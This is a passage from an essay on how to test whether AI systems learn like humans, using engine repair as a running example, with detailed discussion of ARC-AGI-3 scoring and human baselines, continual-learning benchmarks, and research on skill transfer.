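A machine would have an advantage in some of this work. A motorised wrench can turn a reused bolt by exactly 140 degrees, probably more accurately than an amateur could. Fitting the socket squarely onto the bolt and stopping when the bolt creaks are harder. Tie and colleagues left even the joining of furniture parts to people because it needs force sensors and constant adjustment. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of touch feedback as a weakness of ApBot, even though it only has to press buttons.

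The difficulties also make one another worse. If a bolt is hidden, the robot can't use its camera to check whether the bolt is turning or its head is rounding off. If the bolt is also corroded, a wrong guess may mean having to drill it out. A robot that could do each part of the job on a clean engine on a workbench might still fail on a ten-year-old car.

### Should a test of intelligence require hands?

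The importance of testing a robot depends on whether physical skill belongs in a test of human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI. Wozniak's coffee test and the Metaculus model-car criterion both require a machine to handle objects.

People who think the test should leave out physical skill can point to a mechanic who becomes paralysed. The mechanic can no longer hold a wrench but still knows how engines work, and can diagnose faults and learn about new engines. It would be absurd to call this person less intelligent. An AI that directs a helper through a repair is in a similar position. On this view, if a robot drops a bolt, the problem is with its gripper and shouldn't count against the AI's intelligence.

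One answer is that the paralysed mechanic learned the trade with working hands. Years of turning bolts taught the mechanic what a seized one feels like, and that knowledge now shapes the advice. A model that has only read about seized bolts may not know what to ask the helper. Some of the model's success may also be due to the helper's own skill.

A broader objection is that controlling a hand is itself a mental skill. People judge weight, friction and position so easily that they barely notice, but doing so isn't simple. The feel for machines that Matthew Crawford described is knowledge, even though most of it isn't in words. A test that left it out would skip much of what an apprentice spends years learning, in an area where machines are currently weak, and so would be easier for AI systems than actually repairing an engine.

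Both sides have a point, partly because "hands" can mean either the equipment, such as the strength of the arm and the sensitivity of its fingers, or the ability to use that equipment well. Paralysis affects the equipment, so it is reasonable not to count it against the mechanic's intelligence. There is less reason to excuse a system that has a good enough arm but can't work out how to use it.

To tell whether a failure comes from the equipment or from the AI system's ability to learn, a tester could have a person operate the same robot arm by remote control, with the same cameras and sensors. If handy adults couldn't replace the gasket that way after some practice with the controls, the equipment would be inadequate, and the AI system's failure would reveal little about its ability to learn. If they could, the equipment would not account for the failure. The same comparison would help to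 interpret JARVIS's results, although the missed steps in the manual had nothing to do with the arm.

The result of the engine test depends largely on whether the system has to do the physical work or only direct a helper. If it only directs a helper, success depends on how well it reads the manual, chooses tests and responds to what the helper reports. The Jeep example suggests that this sometimes works, so a pass is at least plausible, though nobody has measured how often it would happen with unfamiliar engines. A pass would support the claim that the system can learn to direct an engine repair, but not that it has learned to repair engines, because the helper would have done the physical work.

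If the system has to do the work with a robot, the tests of manual-reading robots give no reason to expect it to pass. Those tests used much simpler objects, and people or designers supplied most of the handling. A failure wouldn't show whether the system had learned what to do, so the tester should also run the version with a helper. If the system passes with the helper but fails with the robot, it has learned the part of the trade that it can put into words.

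## Testing how quickly a system learns when there is no manual

Manuals can be incomplete or wrong. Volkswagen's misfire chart has no branch for bubbles in the coolant, and technicians who followed Xerox's manual for error code E053 checked the wrong parts. A mechanic then has to explore by changing something, watching the result and working out how the machine behaves. Each try on a real engine takes time and may use up parts, so the number of tries matters.

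ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026, measures how quickly a system learns to play small video games that come without instructions. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete nearly all the games in one test set, usually in fewer moves than people needed.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's original set of coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. The program that won a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the later breakthrough to OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, which take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. By July 2026, Claude Opus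 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Both of those versions give the solver all the information at the start, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player must get it by acting. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for its own competition.

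Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell, though many games use only some of these. Nothing changes between turns, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The player learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win. In tu93, one of the public games, the player moves through a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and must learn what the guards do by encountering them.

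The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers can again assume only very basic knowledge, such as how objects and space work, and they cannot use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They also check that the games differ. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both could be less than half as long as two separate programs.

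ARC-AGI-3 tests four abilities, all of which have some equivalent in car repair:

| Ability | In a game | On an engine without a manual |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Pressing a key to see what moves | Moving a coil to see whether the misfire follows it |
| Modelling | Working out when a guard attacks | Working out why the coolant bubbles |
| Goal-setting | Deciding what would count as winning | Deciding what a healthy reading would be |
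| Planning and execution | Finding a route and changing it when a patrol appears | Ordering the tests and changing the order after a surprise |

The engine job is easier in one respect, because the owner has already set the main goal of curing the misfire.

### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They typically got through about nine games. Each person had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before. They were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

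ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true because of how it chose them. It included a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level, and the designers revised or dropped the rest. A forum user who read the whole paper, momom2, complained that this method guarantees a high human score regardless of what a typical person can do.

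ARC Prize's own data supports the complaint. Its table for the 25 public games shows that players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under ARC Prize's scoring rule. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given how many people failed to finish.

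ARC Prize also excluded people who clicked through the games with little effort, apparently because these people had misunderstood how they would be paid. Excluding them probably raised the human results somewhat, as replacing people who give up would raise them in the engine test.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete each level, compared with people. An action is a move that affects the game. Thinking doesn't count, however long it takes or however much it costs. The basic formula is

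level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the system takes, then squaring the ratio so that a system scores low if it tries everything until something works. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is 25%. If the system takes 200, it scores 1%.

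The definition of the human baseline has changed since the launch. At first it was the second-best of ten first-time players, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in March. ARC Prize switched to the median after finding a level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count unreachable. It now ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and takes the middle player, or, if the number of players is even, whichever of the middle two took more actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's September post on Astra's results, also describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level.

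Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 16, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old baseline is 16 actions and the new one is 20, so a system that takes 40 actions now scores 25% instead of 16%. ARC Prize says that this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

People who got stuck on a level don't affect its baseline. On the last level of bp35, the baseline comes from the slower of the two people who reached the end. The system is therefore compared with typical successful players, who may be a small and unusually able minority on hard levels.

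Later levels count for more. In ARC Prize's example of a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15.

| Result in a five-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
| All five levels at the human baseline | 100% |
| All five completed, with twice the baseline actions on level 1 | 95% |
| All five completed, with twice the baseline actions on level 5 | 75% |
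| Levels 1 to 4 at the baseline, level 5 not completed | 67% |

A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, a cap that stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and the text of the paper both give this limit, but the paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 132%. A system's score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so speed on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one. But a system that finishes every level can be a little slower than people on one of them and still get 100%, because the bonus from faster levels offsets the lower score.

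To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. By then the level would be worth only 4%, and ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible. The effect may be larger than that, because the levels come in order. A system that starts slowly, as many apprentices do, could be stopped on level 2 and never reach level 3, even if it would have managed that level easily.

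### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI, and the April version of the paper gives a top score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

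OpenAI had already discovered how much the harness mattered. In July, its researchers looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple games when it could finish Pokémon FireRed. They found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest parts.

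OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the model's history with a summary when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model in a standard way to keep comparisons fair. The same article mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's model through an outdated interface, so the interface may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Opus 5 in July.

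ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. These are Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
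|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance. With better memory, extra reasoning made almost no difference. The 96.7% result with reasoning effort set to "none" suggests that preserved reasoning wasn't the only thing that helped, and that a fuller record of the game may have mattered as much.

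The Standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with models from other companies, because they all play through the same simple interface. Astra's 62.7% on it is therefore the score to compare with Opus 5's 30.16%, although the July dispute is a reason to be cautious about the exact difference. The Provider Adapter harness shows what Astra can do with the memory features its developer intended it to have.

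The Provider Adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize's participants had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier moves. The memory features are the same ones OpenAI uses in its ordinary products, so they don't contain the answers the way a ready-made checklist of Honda's bolt angles would.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness specifically for a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%.

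### Astra's moves and its private notation

With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that an AI system might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person. That is still true of programs that try moves more or less blindly. The leading models, however, tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then use about as few actions as people do.

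Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It developed a shorthand for recording objects, rules and plans. In the game s5i5, the line `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms in a set order. Astra identified the mechanisms by their colour numbers. In another game, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` records where the player will be, what it will be carrying and which way it will face. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had also translated games into algebraic notation in July. ARC Prize considers Astra's notation unusually precise and dense.

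When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, it built tools for each game. For tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened. ARC Prize keeps this trial separate from the human comparison because the human participants couldn't write code.

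Counting actions favors the machine in some respects. ARC Prize paid people to finish games, and a pointless key press lost them only a moment. Some restarted levels to find a shorter solution, but people would probably have used fewer moves if they had been given a reason to save them. Astra could also think for a long time before each move. Its maximum-effort run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game if it covered all 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

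### Could training on similar games explain the result?

As with other tests of learning, a developer could raise the score by training a model on thousands of games that imitate those in the test. The model might learn that the first level usually introduces a control, or that a shape in the corner often shows the target, and then need fewer moves in a new game. Unlike Chollet's formula, the action count doesn't adjust for what a system knew beforehand, so it can't reveal this advantage.

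ARC Prize believes something like this happened to the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not developers intended it. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits.

ARC-AGI-3's designers gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. ARC Prize says its official rankings discount scores from direct targeting as far as possible, but it doesn't control how companies train their models, and its post on Astra gives no details of Astra's training. ARC Prize also monitors the difference between public and private scores for signs of overfitting, but this difference is currently hard to interpret because its documents contradict each other about which games are harder. The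 paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the set used for companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official ranking, which fits the paper's description.

The effect of the harness counts against the simplest suspicion, that developers spent the summer teaching their models to play. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score without any new training, so it already had much of the ability but couldn't use it fully because of poor memory. This doesn't show where the ability came from. ARC Prize had published the public games and hundreds of recordings of people playing them months before Astra came out, and Astra was trained on so much material that it would be surprising if it had seen none of this. But the private games differ enough from the public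 ones that Astra must still have worked out a good deal for itself.

People also bring experience to these games. Anyone who has played video games knows to press the arrow keys and look for something that moves, and ARC Prize didn't restrict its sample to people who had never played one. A better check would have another group design games in a new format, perhaps with sound or a physical control panel, and test people and models before any developer has seen the format. If Astra still matched people on number of actions, training on similar games would be a much weaker explanation for its performance.

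### From a closed game to an unfamiliar engine

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and warned at the launch that a full score would not prove it. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Within those limits, the result is strong. ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows, as it was meant to, that machines learn less efficiently than people from their own experiments.

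Parts of a mechanic's work resemble the games. Swapping the coil between cylinders, like a move in a game, tests an idea about a hidden rule. The computer in Zulali's Jeep is even more like the games, because it responds to commands at once and querying it takes almost no time or effort. A system that explores as Astra does might well find out what an undocumented engine computer can do.

The rest of the engine is harder to learn by experiment than its computer. A leaking gasket may cause a misfire on a cold morning and none in the afternoon, so a mechanic can't trust a single observation as a player of ARC-AGI-3 can. The player can often undo a move or restart the level, but a mechanic can't undo snapping a bolt. The game also shows immediately when a level is complete, whereas a bad repair may seem fine for a week. Counting actions would also be a poor measure of learning speed here, because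 removing the cylinder head and reading a fault code would each count as one action.

A real engine would be easier for the system than the games in ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because the games deliberately exclude learned knowledge and a language model has already learned a great deal about other engines. With an unfamiliar engine, it could rule out many ideas without testing them, as an experienced mechanic would. The games therefore don't measure how well a system combines prior knowledge with what it discovers, which is most of what diagnosis involves.

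ARC-AGI-3 also has little room left to measure improvement, because a score of 99.9% can rise by only a tenth of a point. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged to be more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. ARC Prize is considering recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems) and open-ended innovation for its next benchmarks.

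A more useful next step for the engine question would be to run the simulated diagnosis test without a manual and add intermittent faults, a gauge that is sometimes wrong, and mistakes that can't be undone. Handy adults would work on the same simulated engines and, unlike ARC Prize's participants, earn more for using fewer hours and parts. The human baseline should also include the people who fail.

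## Testing whether skills last and carry over to other domains

A system could find the fault in every simulated engine and still start each one as a beginner. An amateur who has replaced one head gasket usually does the next one faster, and can learn bookkeeping the following year without forgetting how to use a torque wrench. Testing whether a system learns this way takes two experiments. One tests whether the tenth engine is easier than the first because the system has worked on the nine before it. The other tests whether learning to repair engines helps the system learn something unrelated, or at least does no harm.

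### Is the tenth engine easier than the first?

Suppose a system takes 9 hours to repair the first engine and 5 to repair the tenth. The tenth engine may have been easier, so the tester gives it to a second copy of the system that has no record of the other nine. If that copy takes 6 hours, experience accounts for only one of the four hours saved. The tester should make the same comparison for all ten engines and vary their order between runs.

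To find out whether the skill lasts, the tester can give the system the first engine again after a month of other work. People forget too, but they usually relearn faster than they first learned, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found with lists of syllables in the 1880s. The time the system takes to regain its old level is therefore worth recording along with its first score after the break.

### Where a system can keep what it learned

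A language model can use on Friday what it learned on Monday only if its harness saved the information or someone changed its weights.

| Method | What happens after each engine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The harness adds the full record to the model's input | The record becomes expensive, eventually runs out of room and mixes useful material with irrelevant material |
| Written notes | The model writes down what it expects to need | It may omit the detail that matters or record a wrong conclusion |
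| Memory store | Software saves separate facts and retrieves those most similar to the new problem | The most useful memory may not look similar |
| Changed weights | Further training alters the model itself | New training can erase old skills |

Models are not yet very good at writing their own notes. *Leaderboard & Analysis* compared four methods by which models write reusable instructions for themselves. All four improved results, but the best closed only about 45% of the gap between having no instructions and having human-written ones. Notes can also get worse with revision, as GPT-4.1's did during self-play. Si and colleagues point out that grading each version only on new tasks wouldn't reveal this.

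The loss of old skills through new training is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates its discovery to 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that added 1, then on sums that added 2. The network quickly lost the ability to solve the first set. It stored both sets in the same weights, so each adjustment that improved the new answers also changed the old ones.

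Researchers have several partial remedies for a model's forgetting of earlier tasks. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so those examples must be kept. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, which leaves less freedom to learn new tasks. A third approach freezes the original weights and trains a small additional set for each new task.

Methods designed to limit forgetting can work well within one kind of job. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch. The data covered 25 product configurations introduced over five years, and the models had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in use. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often impractical. The methods reduced cost-related measures by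 more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. However, these were not language models, and moving between product configurations is a much smaller change than moving from engine repair to an unrelated skill such as speaking Portuguese.

A language model has also changed its own weights, with modest results. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights was given graded math practice problems and a workspace for editing itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But it withdrew five of its eight attempts in that series, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session also restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another as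 a mechanic's would. Nobody had independently repeated the experiment by late November.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on the comparison between a system with memory and a reset copy. It is unrelated to CL-bench, the test with unfamiliar documents. Its 301 problems are divided into six sequences, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover in the early problems and use in the later ones.

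| Sequence | Problems | What a system can learn for later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those that are currently silent |
| Bug fixing | 19 | How two software projects are organised |
| Patient survival | 20 | What predicts survival from a fictional disease, across five studies that record their data differently |
| Database questions | 40 | What the obscure column names mean and how each table stores prices and dates |
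| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows for different products in three cities |

Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier problems should help with later ones. Some sequences also change partway through. After question 20, a database migration renames a table and changes how other tables store their data, so a system has to notice that part of what it learned is out of date. A mechanic faces the same problem when a manufacturer revises a tightening procedure.

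Asawa and colleagues define gain as the reward a system earns with its memory minus the reward it earns when reset before every problem. To compare sequences with different scoring, they divide this by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward when reset) ÷ (maximum reward − reward when reset)

In the database sequence, a correct answer scores more points the fewer searches it takes, and a wrong answer scores none. The maximum score is 40. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored 22.05 with its memory and 8.20 when reset.

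(22.05 − 8.20) ÷ (40 − 8.20) = about 43.6%

It therefore made a little under half of the improvement it could have made. Asawa and colleagues also report normalised reward, which measures every system against the score of GPT-5.4 without memory, so a weak system that learns a lot can have a high gain but a low reward.

These are the averages over all six sequences for the two models they tested with several kinds of memory:

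| Model | Memory method | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a memory store | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
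| GPT-5.4 | ACE, an evolving playbook | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Leaving the whole history in the input gave the highest reward with both models. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this outperforms dedicated memory systems, but their figures for gain support a weaker claim, since Mem0 did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 leads plain context on gain by 22.4% to 18.9%. The leaderboard covers the same twelve systems as the paper, but its averages differ. GPT-5.4 with a notepad has a gain of 15.6% on the leaderboard and 7.8% in the paper, so I would not put much weight on a lead of a few points.

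The averages also conceal losses. Working out the normalised gain for each sequence from the raw results gives this for Sonnet 4.6:

| Sequence | Full history | Claude Code | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | 16% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% |
| Furniture sales | 71% | 65% | 75% |

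The notepad gave the best result of the three on furniture sales, but at poker Sonnet won far less with its notes than without them. Someone who saw only the average of 18.2% would conclude that the notes helped. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, especially because Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once when reset.

Their examples suggest how experience misleads a model. In the sales sequence, one system assessed its demand forecast for a king-size bed in New York as too high, and then forecast almost no growth for five years. In the next round it assessed that forecast as too low, and predicted growth of about 16% a year. It was reacting to its latest mistake and ignoring the longer record, like a mechanic who replaces the coil on every car because the last one had a bad coil. In the patient sequence, a system had notes on earlier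 studies that recorded relevant traits, but it gave 28 of 36 patient groups the same survival figures because it treated the definitions of those groups as belonging to another study.

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability, the gain on the first problem after conditions change, and plasticity, the gain on the problems that follow. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. However, the split understates retention in some sequences. Only 5 of the 120 poker hands begin a new stage, and the formula weights stability by that share, so even perfect recall of an earlier opponent would add little to measured stability.

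The benchmark's most important weakness is that it has no human baseline. The experts judged that a learner could improve at these tasks, but nobody has published how much people do improve. No system improved much on the patient survival sequence, and without human results we can't tell whether the systems learn badly or the sequence is too hard. Snorkel AI is working on human results for some of the tasks. Another weakness is that the bug-fixing problems come from public software projects that may have been in the models' training data, which would leave less to learn.

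### Newer models and mixed work

Each of the six sequences is a single job, whereas a garage owner may diagnose an engine, answer a customer and do the accounts in one morning. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, mixed the 301 problems with 97 customer-service conversations at a bank. These researchers, from the technology company Meta, compared keeping everything in one history with sorting it into separate ones. In the sorted versions, a language model reads each new problem and decides which earlier experience belongs with it. These are normalised rewards, with a maximum of 1:

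| Model | No memory | One shared history | Sorted histories | Sorted, with a choice of memory method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

One shared history was hardly better than no memory, so the success of plain context on single sequences doesn't extend to mixed work. Most of the improvement came from sorting. The choice of memory method added less, and part of that gain is due to the designers, who picked the five available methods while developing the system on the same six sequences. Three of the five are statistical tools for numerical data.

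Sorting was probably easy here, because a poker hand looks nothing like a bank customer's complaint. Deciding whether a lesson from a Honda applies to a Subaru is harder. Separate histories also prevent damage between domains partly by blocking transfer, since nothing in the engine history can reach the bookkeeping history.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers a wider range of work, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with one chance to revise each failed submission after feedback. For the typical system, this revision added 5.3 percentage points. That gain mainly reflects corrections to the current assignment, and the completion rate also reflects what the model could already do, so neither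 figure isolates what a system carried forward.

There is better evidence that models have begun to improve with practice. Epoch AI has them play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game, ten times while taking notes. Only the last two games count towards the score, which is the number of objectives completed out of 21. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores were still flat over repeated games. Models kept using similar decks and suffered 2.1 units of "fatigue" per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert.

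Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports a change by October. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. Comparing separate runs in this way is a sound measure of learning because a generally stronger model gets no credit for starting well. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models' average scores also passed the human median.

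Epoch AI recruited 15 people for the human comparison, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours and excluded two who dropped out early. The participants' improvement is harder to compare with the models'. Because people can't start afresh, Epoch AI subtracted each person's result in the first two games from their result in the last two. The participants knew the first games wouldn't count, which may have exaggerated how fast they learned.

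### Is on-the-job learning the real bottleneck?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the inability to learn on the job holds AI back more than any weakness in reasoning. He hosts a podcast on AI and had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools to help produce it. He thinks large companies don't use language models more because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them, not because managers are old-fashioned. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they go.

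He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions without having practised. The comparison also applies to engine repair, because the feel of loosening a seized bolt, like that of playing a saxophone, is hard to describe in writing.

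In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching people at it might take another 5 to 10 years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a copy of the essay, also describes AI companies' heavy spending on training models to use particular software, such as Excel. Patel reasons that this training is pointless if models will soon learn at work, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

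That conclusion is too strong. Most American mechanics complete a training programme before they start work, but this doesn't show that they can't learn in a garage. A company might also find it cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. But Patel is right that people don't practise using every program they might need, and a model that fails on any software it wasn't trained to use would lack an important ability.

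Not everyone considers the bottleneck as serious. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi says he is less sceptical on many of these points. One possible reply is that a model doesn't have to change its weights if it can read a long record of its work and keep good notes. Many copies could also share those notes, whereas human apprentices can't share their memories. Opus 5.5's improvement at Earthborne Rangers and the success of plain context on single jobs both support this reply. But a single shared history added almost nothing when Philip and colleagues mixed the jobs, and none of these tests involved manual skill.

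The available benchmarks don't settle the question, partly because Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes a model's weights. A direct test would give one model a year's worth of simulated repairs, once with notes and once with regular weight updates, and compare both with a reset copy. If notes worked as well as updates at an acceptable cost, Patel's objection would be much weaker for work that people can describe in words.

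### How far human skills carry over

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He may be right, but people tend to overestimate how readily they apply their skills to new problems.

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The training helped much less with these, even though the task had barely changed. They concluded that practising one mental function rarely improves another by the same amount, and that improvement carries over to the extent that the tasks share elements. In a case published in 1980, a student practised remembering strings of digits for more than 200 hours and raised his limit from 7 digits to 79, but he could still remember only about six letters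 at a time.

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied the transfer of ideas using a problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people find this solution without help.

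Some participants first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. About 30% of them then solved the tumour problem, rising to about 75% with a hint that the story might help. Most people could therefore use the idea, but many did not think of it without the hint. A tester who tells a system to apply what it learned about engines is giving it the same kind of hint, and a harness that picks out the relevant notes does so to some extent.

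Psychologists disagree about how common transfer is, partly because they use the word for very different things. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a classification to sort this out. It covers what a person learned (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for instance), how the tester measures the effect, and whether the person has to recall the skill unprompted. It then rates how far the new situation is from the old one in six respects:

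| Respect | Near transfer for someone who learned on a Honda | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A Subaru engine | Bookkeeping |
| Place | The same workshop | The side of a road |
| Time | The next day | Several years later |
| Purpose | Another paid repair | A weekend puzzle |
| Company | Working alone again | Working in a team |
| Form | Another job with tools | A written exam |

Repairing a Subaru at the roadside five years after learning engine repair is close to the original task in subject but far from it in place and time, so a single label of "near" or "far" would hide much of the difficulty.

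These findings affect what it means for a machine to learn "as humans do". People can learn engines, then Portuguese, then bookkeeping, largely separately, with one brain and without the later subjects wiping out the earlier ones. We have little reason to expect that learning engines would make a person noticeably better at Portuguese. Some general abilities do carry over, such as reading and knowing how to study, but a language model has those too. A fair test should therefore require a system to learn several unrelated subjects and keep them. It shouldn't require strong transfer between them, because that would exceed what most people can do.

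### Building a cross-domain test

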